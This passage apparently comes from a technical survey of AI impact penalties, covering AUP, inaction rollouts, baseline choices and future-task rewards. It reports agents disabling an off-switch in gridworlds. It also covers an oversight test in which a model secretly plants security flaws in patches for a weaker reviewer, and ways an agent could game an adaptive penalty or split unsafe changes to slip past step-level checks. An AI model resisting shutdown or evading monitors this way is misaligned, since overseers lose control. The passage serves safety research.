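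The comparison agent used proximal policy optimization (PPO), a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, with no impact penalty. The AUP agent also used PPO. It spent its first 100,000 steps exploring at random to produce an auxiliary reward, and the next million learning Q-values for that reward. It then trained on the penalized task while λ rose from 0.001 to 0.1. Training lasted five million steps in all, or six million in the task with more green cells.

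| Task | AUP's side effects as a share of PPO's | AUP's task reward |
|---|---|---|
| Create grey cells | 27.8% | higher than PPO's |
| Create grey cells, more green cells present | 63% | lower than PPO's |
| Create grey cells, yellow cells appearing at random | 39% | 111% of PPO's |
| Remove red cells | about 75% | similar to PPO's |

An agent with a simpler penalty, which penalized it for every cell that differed from the starting state, caused fewer side effects than AUP when removing red cells and in the task with more green cells, though it also earned less reward. The starting state is a reasonable baseline in those tasks because nothing changes by itself. AUP's advantage was clearest in the one task where the world kept changing without the agent. Yellow cells kept appearing at random in that task, and the agent with the simpler penalty wandered about and usually earned no reward.

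The choice of auxiliary reward affected how many side effects the agent caused, for reasons Turner and colleagues could not fully explain. An agent whose auxiliary reward was a random projection of its observations, instead of the learned reward, caused 48% fewer side effects than PPO in the task with random yellow cells, but at best slightly fewer in the other tasks. The researchers were surprised that using four or eight auxiliary rewards gave worse results than using one. The main tests used the same environments the agents had trained in. In separate runs, some with a new environment in every episode, every AUP setting still caused fewer side effects than PPO.

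### Adjusting the weight during use

In all these experiments the designers had to choose λ, or a schedule for it, in advance. Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, adjust it while the agent is working, and they apply the method to language-model agents. At each step, a main agent has a set of possible actions and gives each one a utility score U(s, a). Several overseers, usually weaker models, also score each action. The penalty is

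Δ(s, a) = Σᵢ |qᵢ(s, a) − qᵢ(s, a₀)|

where qᵢ is the score from overseer i and a₀ is a cautious fallback, such as doing nothing. The system chooses the action with the highest U − λΔ. This has the same form as AUP, but the scores can be any numbers at all. They need not measure attainable utility, so a later effect counts only if an overseer takes it into account.

After each action, the system observes a loss ℓ between 0 and 1 and updates the weight:

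λₜ₊₁ = λₜ + η(ℓₜ − α)

The target α is the average loss the designer will accept, and η sets the size of the adjustments. With α at 0.05 and η at 0.3, a loss of 1 raises λ by 0.285 and a safe step lowers it by 0.015. It takes 19 safe steps to cancel one failure, and one failure in 20 steps is the target rate.

Overman and Bayati prove that the average loss over the first T steps is at most

α + ((λ̄ − λ₀)/η + 1)/T

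where λ₀ is the starting weight and λ̄ is a weight at which the system always chooses the fallback. The proof uses λ as a running record of excess losses. Each loss above the target pushes λ up, but once λ reaches λ̄ the system takes only the fallback, whose loss is zero, and λ comes down again. The total excess therefore has a ceiling, and its average shrinks as the run gets longer. For example, with λ̄ at 1, λ₀ at 0 and η at 0.1, the bound after 100 steps is 0.11 above the target.

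The result holds for any sequence of situations, even one that an adversary picks. But it requires the fallback to be harmless in every state and at least one overseer to score every other action differently from the fallback. The system must also observe the loss accurately after each step, although Overman and Bayati prove weaker bounds for noisy or delayed observations.

They tested the method on 300 software issues from SWE-bench Lite, a benchmark based on real code repositories. Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote three patches for each issue. Half the time, on average, it had secret instructions to put a security flaw in the most thorough one. A weaker model, Claude Haiku 4.5, then reviewed each patch ten times, seeing only four random files from the repository each time. Always choosing the most thorough patch solved 29.0% of the issues but let through a deliberate flaw in 55.0% of cases. Always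 choosing the most minimal patch solved 12.0% and let through none. With a target of 5%, the method let through flaws in 5.0% of cases and solved 14.3% of the issues, so it met its target but lost most of the benefit of the more thorough patches.

In *Hero of Kendrickstone*, a text-based game with labels for unethical choices, setting a target of 10% reduced violations from 21.5% to 10.9%, while the average reward fell from 54.0 to 49.0. The paper also compares the method with fixed-weight AUP in a gridworld where the risk of harm changes with the seasons. At nearly the same violation rate, about 22.5%, the reward was 70 with the adjustable weight and 62 with the fixed weight.

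The guarantee limits the average of losses measured one step at a time, so it does not cover the combined effect of a trajectory. An agent could add an unsafe function in one patch and a call to it in another, and if neither patch looks harmful by itself, both count as safe and λ falls twice. The software test could not reveal this problem because each "step" was a complete and separate coding task. The average also weights all steps equally. A target of 5% over 300 steps permits about 15 full losses, and an agent that understood the update rule could behave well until λ was low and then cause a loss where it would do the most damage. Overman and Bayati acknowledge that the method is less suitable for very rare catastrophes.

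A designer could define the loss to depend on earlier actions, so that the second patch counts as harmful. But the proof would still need a harmless fallback in every state, and a robot that has opened the front door on a windy day or thrown a bomb into the air no longer has one.

### Reward functions and trained agents

Turner later added a note to his 2018 post saying that it treats reward functions as specifying an agent's goals, which he now calls a misconception that can seriously damage people's understanding of AI. He thinks a reward signal often acts more like a learning rate for each piece of experience. It changes the system during training, but the system need not end up pursuing the reward. This affects how to read the post's arguments about incentives.

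The offsetting lemma is still valid, since it is about sums, but the step from "this plan scores best" to "the agent will follow this plan" becomes uncertain. That step is sound for the planning agents in the 2019 gridworlds, which searched through possible actions and took the one with the highest score. It also largely holds for Overman and Bayati's method, which applies the penalty when it selects an action, whatever goals the main model may have picked up in training. For an agent that has only trained on penalized rewards, the argument gives a reason to expect certain behaviour, but experiments have to show whether it appears. Such an agent might never put the vase back because it never tried this in training, or it might keep putting it back out of habit under a penalty that gives it no credit for doing so.

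The SafeLife results already contained a sign of this gap. In two of the four tasks, the AUP agent earned more task reward than PPO, which had no penalty. This could not have happened if PPO had earned the most reward possible. Turner and colleagues suggested that the penalty might be guiding learning towards better policies, an effect one would not predict from an analysis of optimal plans.

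## Delayed effects and what inaction rollouts catch

Some effects of an action take several steps to appear. A step-level penalty may miss them because it compares the action's outcome with the baseline before they appear, and by the time they do, the baseline includes them too. Inaction rollouts are the usual remedy, but they have their own problems.

### How a delayed effect escapes

In *Tradeoff between desirable properties for baseline choices in impact measures*, Victoria Krakovna (posting as Vika, 2020) describes an agent that drops a vase from a high-rise building. Just after the drop, the vase is still whole in the air. By the time it hits the ground, the agent's latest action is a different one, and the vase would have broken with or without that action. Both branches of the comparison contain a broken vase, so the break adds nothing to the penalty.

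This is true of a deviation measure that depends only on the vase's present condition. Attainable utility also accounts for future steps. Suppose an auxiliary reward function gives 1 for every step that the vase stays whole, with γ at 0.9. The attainable utility is then 10 while the vase is in the agent's hand. If the vase falls for three steps and the agent cannot catch it, the attainable utility is only 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 = 2.71. Dropping the vase therefore adds 7.29 to the penalty immediately, without any rollout.

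An attainable utility penalty misses delayed harm when the agent could still prevent it after acting. Krakovna and colleagues use the example of an agent that puts a vase on a conveyor belt. If the agent has time to take the vase off, the attainable utility is still 10, so putting it on the belt adds no penalty. The agent then does nothing while the vase moves along, which matches the baseline, so those steps add no penalty either. The vase falls off the end and breaks, and the total penalty is zero.

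### The off-switch calculation

Turner and colleagues illustrate the same problem with an agent that will be shut down unless it disables its off-switch within the first two steps. The only auxiliary reward function gives 1 for every step the agent is on. According to the paper, the Q-value is 1/(1 − γ) for disabling the switch immediately and γ/(1 − γ) for doing nothing. With γ at 0.9, these values are 10 and 9.

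| Comparison at the first step | Values | Penalty for disabling the switch |
|---|---|---|
| With doing nothing for one step | 10 and 9 | 1 |
| With actual shutdown | 10 and 0 | 10 |

Doing nothing has a high Q-value because a Q-value assumes optimal behaviour from the next step onwards. If the goal is to stay on, the optimal behaviour after doing nothing for one step is to disable the switch. So the penalty compares disabling the switch now with disabling it one step later, rather than with being shut down.

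The paper's value for doing nothing is arguably too low. The agent is still on while it waits, so waiting and then disabling the switch should also be worth 10. The one-step penalty would then be zero, which makes the problem worse. At the second step, doing nothing leads to shutdown, so disabling the switch then would add at least 9 to the penalty. The agent can avoid nearly all of this penalty by disabling the switch one step earlier.

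This happened in the Correction gridworld. Model-free AUP, which used the one-step comparison, disabled the switch unless λ was so high that the agent never reached its goal. The planning version of AUP used the same learned Q-values for its auxiliary rewards but compared them after a rollout, and it left the switch alone. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* reports that the length of the rollout made little difference as long as it covered the relevant events. The planning agent also had a perfect model of the world, so the test did not fully isolate the effect of the rollout, but the calculation above explains the result well.

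### How a rollout works

Suppose the agent takes action aₜ in state sₜ and arrives in sₜ₊₁. An inaction rollout then has three stages:

1. A model of the world predicts s′ₜ₊₁, the state that would have followed from ∅.
2. Starting from both sₜ₊₁ and s′ₜ₊₁, the model simulates the agent doing nothing for the same number of steps.
3. The penalty compares the two simulated futures, either at every step along the way or at one later step.

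In a comment on *Stepwise inaction and non-indexical impact measures*, a forum post about agents that build other agents, Krakovna describes inaction rollouts as comparing an action followed by k no-ops with k + 1 no-ops. The two futures differ only in their first action. If that action puts a vase on a conveyor belt, the vase breaks only in the first future, so the action that caused the damage incurs the penalty.

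Krakovna and colleagues compare the futures at every step. Let Iᵏ(s) be the state after k no-ops from s, in a deterministic world. For each source of value x, such as an auxiliary reward function or the reachability of a particular state, they define a rollout value:

RVₓ(s) = (1 − γ) · Σₖ γᵏ · Vₓ(Iᵏ(s))

The sum runs from k = 0 to infinity, and the factor 1 − γ makes the weights add up to 1. The penalty is then

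d(sₜ₊₁; s′ₜ₊₁) = Σₓ wₓ · f(RVₓ(s′ₜ₊₁) − RVₓ(sₜ₊₁))

where wₓ is the weight of each source of value. The function f keeps only losses or takes the absolute value, depending on the measure. For the simpler measure, which asks only whether the agent can return to the baseline state, the paper averages reachability along the rollouts:

d(sₜ₊₁; s′ₜ₊₁) = 1 − (1 − γ) · Σₖ γᵏ · Reach(Iᵏ(sₜ₊₁); Iᵏ(s′ₜ₊₁))

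A program can compute the rollout value one step at a time, because the sum implies that RVₓ(s) = (1 − γ) · Vₓ(s) + γ · RVₓ(I(s)). The recursion printed in the paper multiplies the last term by an extra 1 − γ, so it does not match the sum. The implementation assumed a deterministic world, and the off-switch world is not deterministic, so the paper has no results for the stepwise baseline there.

If the vase on the belt breaks after two no-ops, its value is 10 at k = 0 and k = 1, and 0 after that. The rollout value is 0.1 × (10 + 9) = 1.9. Without the agent's action it would be 10, so the penalty is 8.1. In general, damage that appears after k no-ops is weighted by γᵏ.

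AUP instead compares the futures at a single later step. This is easier to compute, but Krakovna and colleagues point out that it ignores effects that appear after that step. With a single comparison after nine no-ops, the two versions give these penalties for the vase:

| No-ops before the vase breaks | Discounted sum | Single comparison |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 8.1 | 10 |
| 9 | 3.9 | 10 |
| 20 | 1.2 | 0 |

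The last entry assumes that the agent could still rescue the vase at the moment of comparison. The discounted sum gives some weight to every effect, but very little to slow ones. A single comparison gives full weight to effects that appear by its chosen step, except temporary ones that have ended by then, such as a wet floor that has dried.

Every rollout in the 2019 gridworlds ended at time step nine, so later actions had shorter rollouts. The penalty would include an effect that takes four steps to appear if the agent caused it at step two, but could miss it if the agent caused it at step eight.

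The discounted sum has another weakness, because it averages each future before comparing them. If an action makes some value 1 higher for seven steps and 1 lower ever after, the gain contributes about 0.52 and the loss about 0.48, leaving a penalty of 0.04. Comparing the futures step by step and adding up the absolute differences would avoid this cancellation.

### Penalties for harm that will not happen

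If an action needs a follow-up, an inaction rollout predicts harm that the agent is about to prevent.

On a winding road, a car reaches a bend every three steps and crashes if the agent does not steer. Suppose an auxiliary reward function has an attainable utility of 10 while the car is intact and 0 after a crash. If the agent steers round one bend and then does nothing, the car stays intact for three more steps, so its rollout value is 0.1 × (10 + 9 + 8.1) = 2.71. If the agent does nothing at the bend, the car crashes immediately and the rollout value is 0. With an absolute-value measure, steering adds 2.71 to the penalty. After twenty bends the total is 54.2, even though the car is undamaged. In her comments on *Stepwise inaction and non-indexical impact measures*, Krakovna calls this repeated penalty a general problem with inaction rollouts.

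A measure that counts only losses does not penalize steering, since the car is better off than in the baseline. But it penalizes setting off, because the simulated car pulls out of its parking space and crashes at the first bend.

The simulated crash also makes the penalty understate real damage. Suppose clean seats are worth 10, and the agent spills coffee on them three steps before a crash that happens in both simulated futures. The stain makes a difference only for those three steps, so the penalty is 2.71 instead of 10, the same as for steering round one bend. A single comparison after the crash would penalize neither action, because the car is wrecked in both futures.

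Lindner and colleagues give the example of an agent that jumps. In the rollout, the agent does nothing after takeoff, so it cannot plan its landing and falls. If the fall would reduce some attainable utility from 10 to 0, a comparison after the simulated fall adds a penalty of 10 for jumping. Doing nothing in mid-air would have led to the fall, so an absolute measure adds another 10 for landing safely, and the total penalty for a harmless jump is 20.

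They propose developing other rollout policies, such as the agent's current policy. The simulation after the jump would then include the landing the agent actually plans. They regard inaction as the logical choice for the baseline future and would change only the rollout policy for the future that follows the agent's action.

Having the rollouts follow the policy removes the imaginary fall, but it can count real damage many times. Suppose a robot's policy will break a vase on its tenth step. With inaction rollouts, the first nine steps add no penalty, because the robot would stop before reaching the vase, and the tenth adds 10. With rollouts that follow the policy, the vase ends up broken in all ten, so a late comparison gives a total penalty of 100.

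A designer could instead use the robot's policy in both futures. *(In)action rollouts*, another forum post, defines rollouts for any fixed policy, including doing nothing, and applies the same one from both starting states. But if the robot's policy breaks the vase, a robot that pauses for one step will break it on the next. Both futures then contain a broken vase, so the penalty is zero, much like in the off-switch calculation.

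Rolling out the agent's policy also removes the protection against harm if the agent is shut down halfway through a plan. The bomb-juggling robot would incur no penalty for throwing the bombs, because it plans to catch every one. The penalty now depends on the policy it is supposed to shape, so an agent might lower the penalty by restricting what it will do later.

Turner suggests a more modest change in a comment on Vika's post. The designer could train a simple policy to represent what normally happens and use it in place of inaction in the stepwise baseline. If the rollouts also used a basic driving policy that keeps to the road, the car would stay intact in both futures. Ordinary steering would then add little or nothing to the penalty, while spilled coffee would count in full. This looks like a better solution for driving than rolling out the agent's full policy, but someone still has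 to decide what counts as normal for each task.

### No reason to undo the damage

Inaction rollouts also fail when the task requires an action that will cause harm unless the agent later prevents it. The action incurs a penalty for the expected harm immediately, and preventing the harm afterwards does not remove the penalty.

Krakovna and colleagues model the example of the robot and the front door as a small decision process in a 2020 paper. Once the robot is outside, with the door open and the vase still whole, it can go straight to the shop or close the door first.

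Suppose the vase is worth 10 when whole and 0 when broken, and the penalty compares the two futures after the wind has had time to break it.

| Action | Vase after the action and inaction | Vase after inaction alone | Penalty, losses only | Penalty, absolute value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open the door | broken | whole | 10 | 10 |
| Go to the shop, door open | broken | broken | 0 | 0 |
| Close the door | whole | broken | 0 | 10 |
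| Go to the shop, door closed | whole | whole | 0 | 0 |

Leaving the door open gives a total penalty of 10 under either measure. Closing it gives 10 if only losses count and 20 with absolute values. The paper says the penalty gives the robot no reason to close the door. With absolute values, the penalty gives the robot a reason to leave it open. Even when the penalties are equal, the robot leaves the door open because closing it takes an extra step and delays the task reward.

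If the rollout followed the robot's own policy, as Lindner and colleagues suggest, a robot that planned to close the door would incur no penalty for opening it. With a losses-only measure, the total penalty would be 0 for closing the door and 10 for leaving it open, which would give the robot the right incentive. With an absolute measure, the total would be 10 in both cases, because closing the door would still save a vase that inaction would have broken.

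The other example in Vika's post is a car that has to drive along a straight road from A to B. Once the car has accelerated, it keeps moving at a constant speed if the agent does nothing. A pedestrian is crossing at a red light ahead. The agent can let the car run the light and hit the pedestrian, or it can stop the car and then accelerate again.

Let the pedestrian's safety be worth 10. When the agent first accelerates, the rollout predicts that the car will hit the pedestrian, so the penalty is 10. After that, the car will hit the pedestrian if the agent does nothing (∅). A stepwise baseline always gives ∅ a penalty of zero, so running the light adds no further penalty. Braking also adds no penalty under a losses-only measure, but it adds 10 under an absolute measure because it saves the pedestrian.

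Adjusting λ does not help. Suppose reaching B is worth 1, γ is 0.9, and the car gets there on its third move if it runs the light and on its fourth if it stops. At the start, the plans are worth:

| Plan | Losses only | Absolute value |
|---|---|---|
| Stay at A | 0 | 0 |
| Run the light | 0.81 − 10λ | 0.81 − 10λ |
| Stop at the light | 0.729 − 10λ | 0.729 − 19λ |

The car runs the light when λ is below 0.081 and never leaves A when λ is above that value. Stopping at the light is never the best plan. The penalty affects whether the agent starts the journey, but gives it no reason to drive safely afterwards.

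In the comments on Vika's post, Armstrong argued that the example shows a need for more information about what things mean to people, since killing a pedestrian is bad but making a pigeon fly off the road is fine. Vika replied that the deviation measure should handle that difference, because hitting a pedestrian removes more options than startling a pigeon. Her example concerns the baseline, which gives the agent no reason to undo either effect. The calculation supports her on this point. Raising the pedestrian's value from 10 to 1,000 would make the agent less willing to set off, but it would not make stopping at the light better than running it.

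The stepwise baseline gives the agent no reason to undo any of its effects. This prevents offsetting, but it also leaves the robot with no incentive to close the door. Vika argues that undoing an effect is bad if the effect is part of the task and good if it is only a by-product. The stepwise baseline does not make this distinction. The initial inaction baseline would give the robot a reason to close the door, but also a reason to break the rescued vase.

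### Scoring several steps together

Naiff and Goel consider comparing a whole policy with inaction over a fixed window of steps. This is the one-step comparison when the window is one step long and the initial inaction baseline when it covers the whole episode. Windows of other lengths fall between the two.

The penalty works well in the earlier examples when one window contains both an action and its follow-up. If the robot opens the door, closes it and walks to the shop within the window, the vase is whole in both futures and the penalty is zero. If it leaves the door open, the penalty is 10. If a car starts at A and stops at the red light, it does not endanger the pedestrian, and that part of its penalty is zero. Running the light adds 10. An agent that jumps can also plan its landing within the window.

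However, offsetting becomes worthwhile again inside the window. Suppose the window lasts five steps and a vase will fall off a conveyor belt at step 3. The robot takes the vase off the belt at step 1 and earns its reward. If it leaves the vase safe, the vase is whole at the end of the window but would have broken without the robot, so the penalty is 10. If the robot puts the vase back at step 2 and it breaks at step 5, the penalty is zero. With a window of only two steps, the vase would be whole in both futures and the robot would have no reason to put it back.

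The penalty can still miss effects that occur after the window ends. If the robot puts a vase on a belt that takes eight steps to reach the end, a five-step window ends while the vase is intact and the robot could still save it. The next window starts with the vase already on the belt, so its fall is part of the baseline. The robot can therefore let the vase break without a penalty in either window.

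An inaction rollout at the end of each window would detect the broken vase, but the front door problem would return at the boundary between windows. If the robot opens the door on the last step of one window, the rollout adds the penalty for the broken vase then, and closing the door in the next window does not remove that penalty.

For the same reason, the agent has to finish one window before starting another. If it starts a new five-step window after every action, then once the door is open, the new baseline is a house where the wind breaks the vase, so the agent is again not penalized for leaving the door open. The designer must therefore either commit the agent to its policy for the whole window or keep the original starting point when the agent replans.

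A window does not solve the winding road problem either. If the window begins while the car is moving, the baseline future contains a crash, and an absolute measure penalizes the agent for preventing it. Longer windows make this less frequent. The method also requires a better model of the world. Vika notes in her comments that an inaction rollout only has to predict what happens after no-ops, whereas simulating the agent's policy requires a complete model.

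Naiff and Goel prefer short windows, but that does not settle how long a window should be, because harm and reliance on the agent's work can develop at very different speeds. A leaking pipe may take months to rot a floor, while people may start using a newly cleared room the same day. A window long enough to cover the damage to the floor would extend past the point when people began to rely on the room.

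## Comparing with never having acted: initial baselines and future tasks

A stepwise baseline starts each comparison from the state the agent has just produced, so a robot that has opened the front door gains nothing by closing it. The initial inaction baseline is always the world in which the agent never acted, so an effect adds to the penalty at every step from when it appears until the agent undoes it or the episode ends.

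The initial baseline covers delayed effects without any inaction rollout. A vase dropped from a tall building is still whole in the baseline world, so the penalty applies from the moment the vase hits the ground. The agent also has a reason to prevent harm it has set in motion. In the red-light example, no value of λ made the car stop under the stepwise baseline. Under the initial baseline, if we count only the pedestrian, running the light is worth 0.81 − 17.1λ and stopping is worth 0.729, so the car stops whenever λ is above about 0.005.

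But the rescued vase is also a difference from the baseline world, where it broke on the conveyor belt, and this difference counts at every step. Even a measure that counts only losses can reward the robot for putting the vase back, if it discounts reachability by a factor of 0.9 per step. In the baseline world the vase is already broken, so the reachability of a state with a broken vase is 1. If the robot needs four steps to break the rescued vase, the reachability of that state is only 0.9⁴, or about 0.66, and the measure treats the difference as a loss.

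Victoria Krakovna and colleagues preferred the stepwise baseline for this reason in the 2019 version of their paper on relative reachability. Krakovna later changed her mind, saying in a 2021 interview on the podcast AXRP that some offsetting is good and that the stepwise baseline rules out all of it.

### The trade-off as an argument

Krakovna set out her reasons in the 2020 forum post she published as Vika. They amount to an argument with four premises:

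1. Some tasks require an action that will do harm later unless the agent takes a further action to prevent it.
2. An impact penalty gives the agent a reason to take that further action only if undoing an effect lowers the total.
3. A baseline describes a state of the world and does not separate the purpose of the task from its by-products.
4. So a penalty that rewards the agent for undoing by-products also rewards it for undoing the purpose of the task.

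If the premises hold, a designer who uses an inaction baseline has to choose between an agent that leaves the door open and one that puts the vase back, unless something other than the baseline distinguishes the two cases.

Vika adds that the starting-state baseline avoids the trade-off but introduces interference. It avoids the trade-off in the conveyor belt example, where the vase starts out whole, but not in general. If the task is to move a chair, the moved chair deviates from the starting state at every later step, so the robot has a reason to move it back once it has its reward.

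Premise 4 is weaker than it looks because it also depends on the deviation measure. In Krakovna's 2019 tests, the initial baseline did not lead to offsetting when the measure counted only permanent losses. A vase broken by the wind is a permanent loss, so the robot should still close the door. This combination seems to handle both cases, but it ignores any disruption the agent could reverse, no matter how long the repair would take. In the same tests, it also led the agent to disable its off-switch. It can also fail when the task is meant to cause a delayed, permanent change. If a robot earns its reward for putting eggs in a hot pan and the eggs set three steps later, it can avoid the penalty by tipping them out before they set.

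Premise 2 also has an exception. If the stepwise comparison counts only losses and its rollouts follow the robot's own policy, as Lindner and colleagues propose, the robot has a reason to close the door, and putting the rescued vase back still adds 10. But such rollouts no longer protect against a shutdown halfway through the plan. The trade-off therefore holds for the standard inaction baselines and rollouts, but it is not an impossibility result.

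### Paying only while the task stays done

Vika's preferred remedy is to keep the initial baseline and change the task reward. The robot at the conveyor belt was rewarded once for removing the vase, whether or not the vase stayed safe afterwards. The designer can instead reward the robot at every step when the vase is off the belt.

In the earlier version of this example, the episode lasted 20 steps and the rescued vase added 0.1 to the weighted penalty at each of the last 18. With a reward of 1 per step, leaving the vase safe is worth 20 − 1.8 = 18.2 and putting it back at step 2 is worth 1 − 0.2 = 0.8, so the robot leaves it safe.

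Another fault in the old reward supports this diagnosis. Krakovna told AXRP that in the first version of the environment, the agent repeatedly put the vase on the belt and took it off again to collect the reward. She fixed this by changing the environment so that the agent could not catch up with a vase it had put back.

Lindner and colleagues object that a reward large enough to prevent offsetting may also be large enough to make the agent ignore side effects. Suppose the quickest way to the vase also breaks a lamp, which adds 0.04 to the weighted penalty at each of the 20 steps, or 0.8 in total. A safer route rescues the vase one step later. If the reward is 1 per step, the robot breaks the lamp, because the delay would lose it more reward than the 0.8 penalty. If the reward is below about 0.1 per step, the robot does nothing. It takes the safer route and leaves the vase off the belt only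 if the reward is between about 0.1 and 0.8 per step. The remedy works here, but the designer has to take the size of the penalty into account when setting the reward.

They raise two more problems. Many tasks have no finished state and instead produce rewards throughout the episode. An agent that earns a reward for every step after finishing also has a reason to avoid shutdown, which would end those rewards.

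Daniel Filan, who interviewed Krakovna, questioned whether designers could specify the rewards at all. If an AI system finds a cure for cancer, the cured people live longer and do many things they would not otherwise have done. These are all consequences of the task, and a designer would have to reward enough of them to outweigh the penalty. Krakovna was not sure this was feasible. Listing the good results of a task is probably easier than listing everything the agent should leave alone, but it is still hard for a task this large.

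### Restarting the baseline at each reward

The other remedy leaves the task reward unchanged. Whenever the agent earns a reward, the baseline restarts from the current state, so the comparison is with a world in which the agent does nothing from that point on.

On the conveyor belt, the robot earns its reward of 1 at step 1, and the new baseline starts with the vase off the belt. Leaving the vase there adds no penalty. If the robot puts it back at step 2, the vase breaks at step 5 and adds a penalty of 0.1 at each of the last 16 steps, for a total value of −0.6. The robot therefore leaves the vase off the belt. In the front door example, the robot earns its reward only at the shop, so the baseline still has a closed door and an intact vase while the robot is leaving the house.

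However, if the robot reaches the shop before the wind breaks the vase, the baseline restarts with the door open and the damage never counts. Vika therefore adds inaction rollouts at each restart and at the end of the episode. These would detect the open door, but they would also register the rescued vase as a difference from the old baseline. The robot could avoid this difference by using the tilted shelf described earlier, which lets the vase slide off and break after the robot has its reward.

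Filan's example of a nuclear power plant is harder. An agent builds the plant, earns its reward, and the plant then starts to pollute. After the restart, the pollution is part of the baseline. A rollout at the restart can add a penalty for it, but cleaning up later does not remove that penalty, so the agent has no reason to clean up. The method also depends on rewards being rare. If an agent earned a reward at every step, the baseline would restart at every step and be the same as the stepwise baseline. Krakovna described this kind of reset as "a bit hacky" and said she had no good answer.

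Lindner and colleagues suggest that a causal graph could separate the two kinds of offsetting. The designer marks the state that completes the task, and the agent may undo anything except the effects of that state. The agent must leave the vase safe, because that is an effect of completing the rescue, but it may close the door, because opening it was only a step on the way to the shop. However, the pollution is also an effect of the finished plant, so this rule would forbid the agent from cleaning it up unless the designer also specified which effects of completing the task are welcome.

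### Deriving a penalty from future tasks

In *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks*, Krakovna and colleagues start from the premise that side effects matter because people may want the agent to do something else later in the same environment. For example, breaking a vase is a problem because somebody may want to put flowers in it.

They model this as two tasks in a row. The agent knows the first but not the second, and the second starts wherever the first one stopped. They interpret the discount factor γ as the probability that the current task continues for another step, so it ends with probability 1 − γ at each ordinary step and always ends in a terminal state. A new task i then comes from a distribution F. Each task has one goal state, and the agent earns 1 for reaching it. If that takes N steps, the reward is worth γ^N, so the value Vᵢ(s) of the task from state s is the expected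 value of γ^N under the best policy. The agent's expected return from the unknown task gives the auxiliary reward:

r_aux(s) = β · D(s) · Σᵢ F(i) · Vᵢ(s)

D(s) is 1 in a terminal state and 1 − γ elsewhere. β weights future tasks relative to the current one. In the paper, every state is equally likely to be the next goal.

The six-square room has eleven states, and so eleven possible future tasks. With γ at 0.9, their average value is 0.81 if the robot reaches its goal with the vase whole and 0.47 if the vase is broken. The rewards after every move add up to 0.9 + 0.47β for the straight route and 0.729 + 0.81β for the way round. The robot goes round when β is above about 0.5. When β is above about 28, it never finishes and waits in the bottom middle square, which is closest on average to the possible goals. Krakovna and colleagues choose the highest β at which the agent still completes its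 task.

If the only possible future task is to return to the starting state, the future task reward becomes the older reversibility reward, which favours actions the agent can undo. The reversibility reward gives no guidance when the current task requires a permanent change, because the agent can't return to the starting state whatever else it does. With many possible future tasks, the agent still has a reason to limit the damage.

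### Interference, and a formal definition

The plain version of this reward leads to interference. Suppose a plate of sushi is in front of a hungry person. If the agent does nothing, the person eats the sushi, and it is gone for good. The agent can instead keep the sushi away from the person. Two future tasks are equally likely, one that requires a state with the sushi and one that requires a state without it.

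An agent that keeps the sushi can complete either task, though the task without the sushi takes one step longer, while an agent that lets the person eat can complete only that task. With γ at 0.9 and β at 1, the auxiliary reward after the first step totals 0.855 for keeping the sushi and 0.45 for letting the person eat. In general, Krakovna and colleagues show that the agent gains by interfering whenever F(sushi) > (1 − γ) · F(no sushi). With γ at 0.9, a designer could remove this incentive through the choice of F only by making the task without the sushi at least ten times as likely as the task with it.

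Their formal definition sets the task reward to zero everywhere, so only the auxiliary reward remains. The value of a policy π is then

W_π(s₀) = E[Σₖ γᵏ · r_aux(sₖ)]

Let π′ be the baseline policy, such as always doing nothing. An interference incentive exists if there is a policy π_int for which

W_π_int(s₀) > W_π′(s₀)

An agent with no task should have no reason to depart from the baseline policy. In the sushi example, it does have a reason, because keeping the sushi scores higher than following the baseline.

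Filan pointed out in the AXRP interview that the definition specifies which policy should be best but does not rank the others. That ranking matters once the agent has a task, because it then has to depart from the baseline. An auxiliary reward of 1 for following the baseline exactly and 0 for everything else would satisfy the definition, but an agent walking to its goal would be indifferent between leaving the sushi alone and taking it on the way. Krakovna agreed that the definition was not final.

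### The reference agent

To remove the interference incentive, Krakovna and colleagues add an imaginary reference agent. After T steps of the current task, the real agent is in state s_T. The reference agent has followed the baseline policy for the same T steps and is in state s′_T. Both then set out for the goal of the future task by the best route, and whichever arrives first waits there for the other. The real agent earns the future reward only when both have arrived. If the two need N and N′ steps, the value of the task is

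Vᵢ(s_T, s′_T) = E[γ^max(N, N′)]

In the sushi example, the person has eaten the sushi in the reference agent's world. The reference agent can never complete a task that needs the sushi, so the real agent earns nothing for keeping it. The total after the first step is now 0.405 for keeping the sushi and 0.45 for letting the person eat it.

A short general proof shows that no policy can score higher than the baseline policy when there is no task reward. The larger of N and N′ is never less than N′, so no policy can earn more than γ^N′ per future task at any step. An agent that follows the baseline policy is always in the same state as the reference agent, so N equals N′ and it earns exactly that amount.

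This requires a deterministic environment. In the paper's example of a random environment, a person comes into the room and knocks over a vase 10% of the time. Suppose random events are independent in the real world and the reference agent's world. If the agent does nothing, the vase is whole in both with probability 0.9 × 0.9, or 0.81. If the agent keeps the person out, the probability rises to 0.9, so the agent again has an incentive to interfere. Krakovna and colleagues suggest using the same random events in both worlds, so that the person knocks over the vase in both or in neither. The agent then gains nothing by keeping the person out. A simulator can do this by reusing its random seed, but they do not know how to do it elsewhere.

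The proof also uses the weight 1 − γ at every step, so it does not cover terminal states, where the weight is 1. An agent that ends the episode before the person eats the sushi is compared with a reference agent that could still use the sushi. The agent can score higher by ending the episode early than by waiting. Although the agent does not touch the sushi, this is still an incentive to depart from the baseline policy under the formal definition.

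### What the future-task assumption justifies

Turner, Saxena and Tadepalli (2022), in *Formalizing the Problem of Side Effect Regularization*, study a more general version of the same problem. A person knows the true reward function and reveals it to the agent with probability p at each step. Until then, the agent knows only a distribution of possible reward functions. They prove that the best policy before the announcement maximizes

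R′(s) = (1 − p) · E[R(s)] + p · E[V_R(s)]

with a discount factor of (1 − p)γ. The first term is the average reward the agent can expect now, and the second is its ability to pursue whatever reward function the person reveals. They treat the future-task reward as approximately a special case in which each possible reward function favours a single state.

Turner and colleagues also give a form that resembles an impact penalty, with an initial inaction baseline. It subtracts the plain difference between the values of the baseline state and the actual state. The baseline value is the same whatever the agent does, so subtracting it cannot change which policy is best, and the agent would still keep the sushi.

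The assumption about future tasks therefore supports the plain reward, including the interference it causes. If completing future tasks were all that mattered, the agent would be right to keep the sushi. Comparing with the reference agent adds a separate judgement, that the agent should allow options to disappear when it is not the cause. That judgement is reasonable, especially when the options belong to someone else, but it needs its own defence. Turner and colleagues mention the related danger that an agent that maximizes its own ability to pursue goals may prevent people from correcting it.

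### Initial mode and stepwise mode

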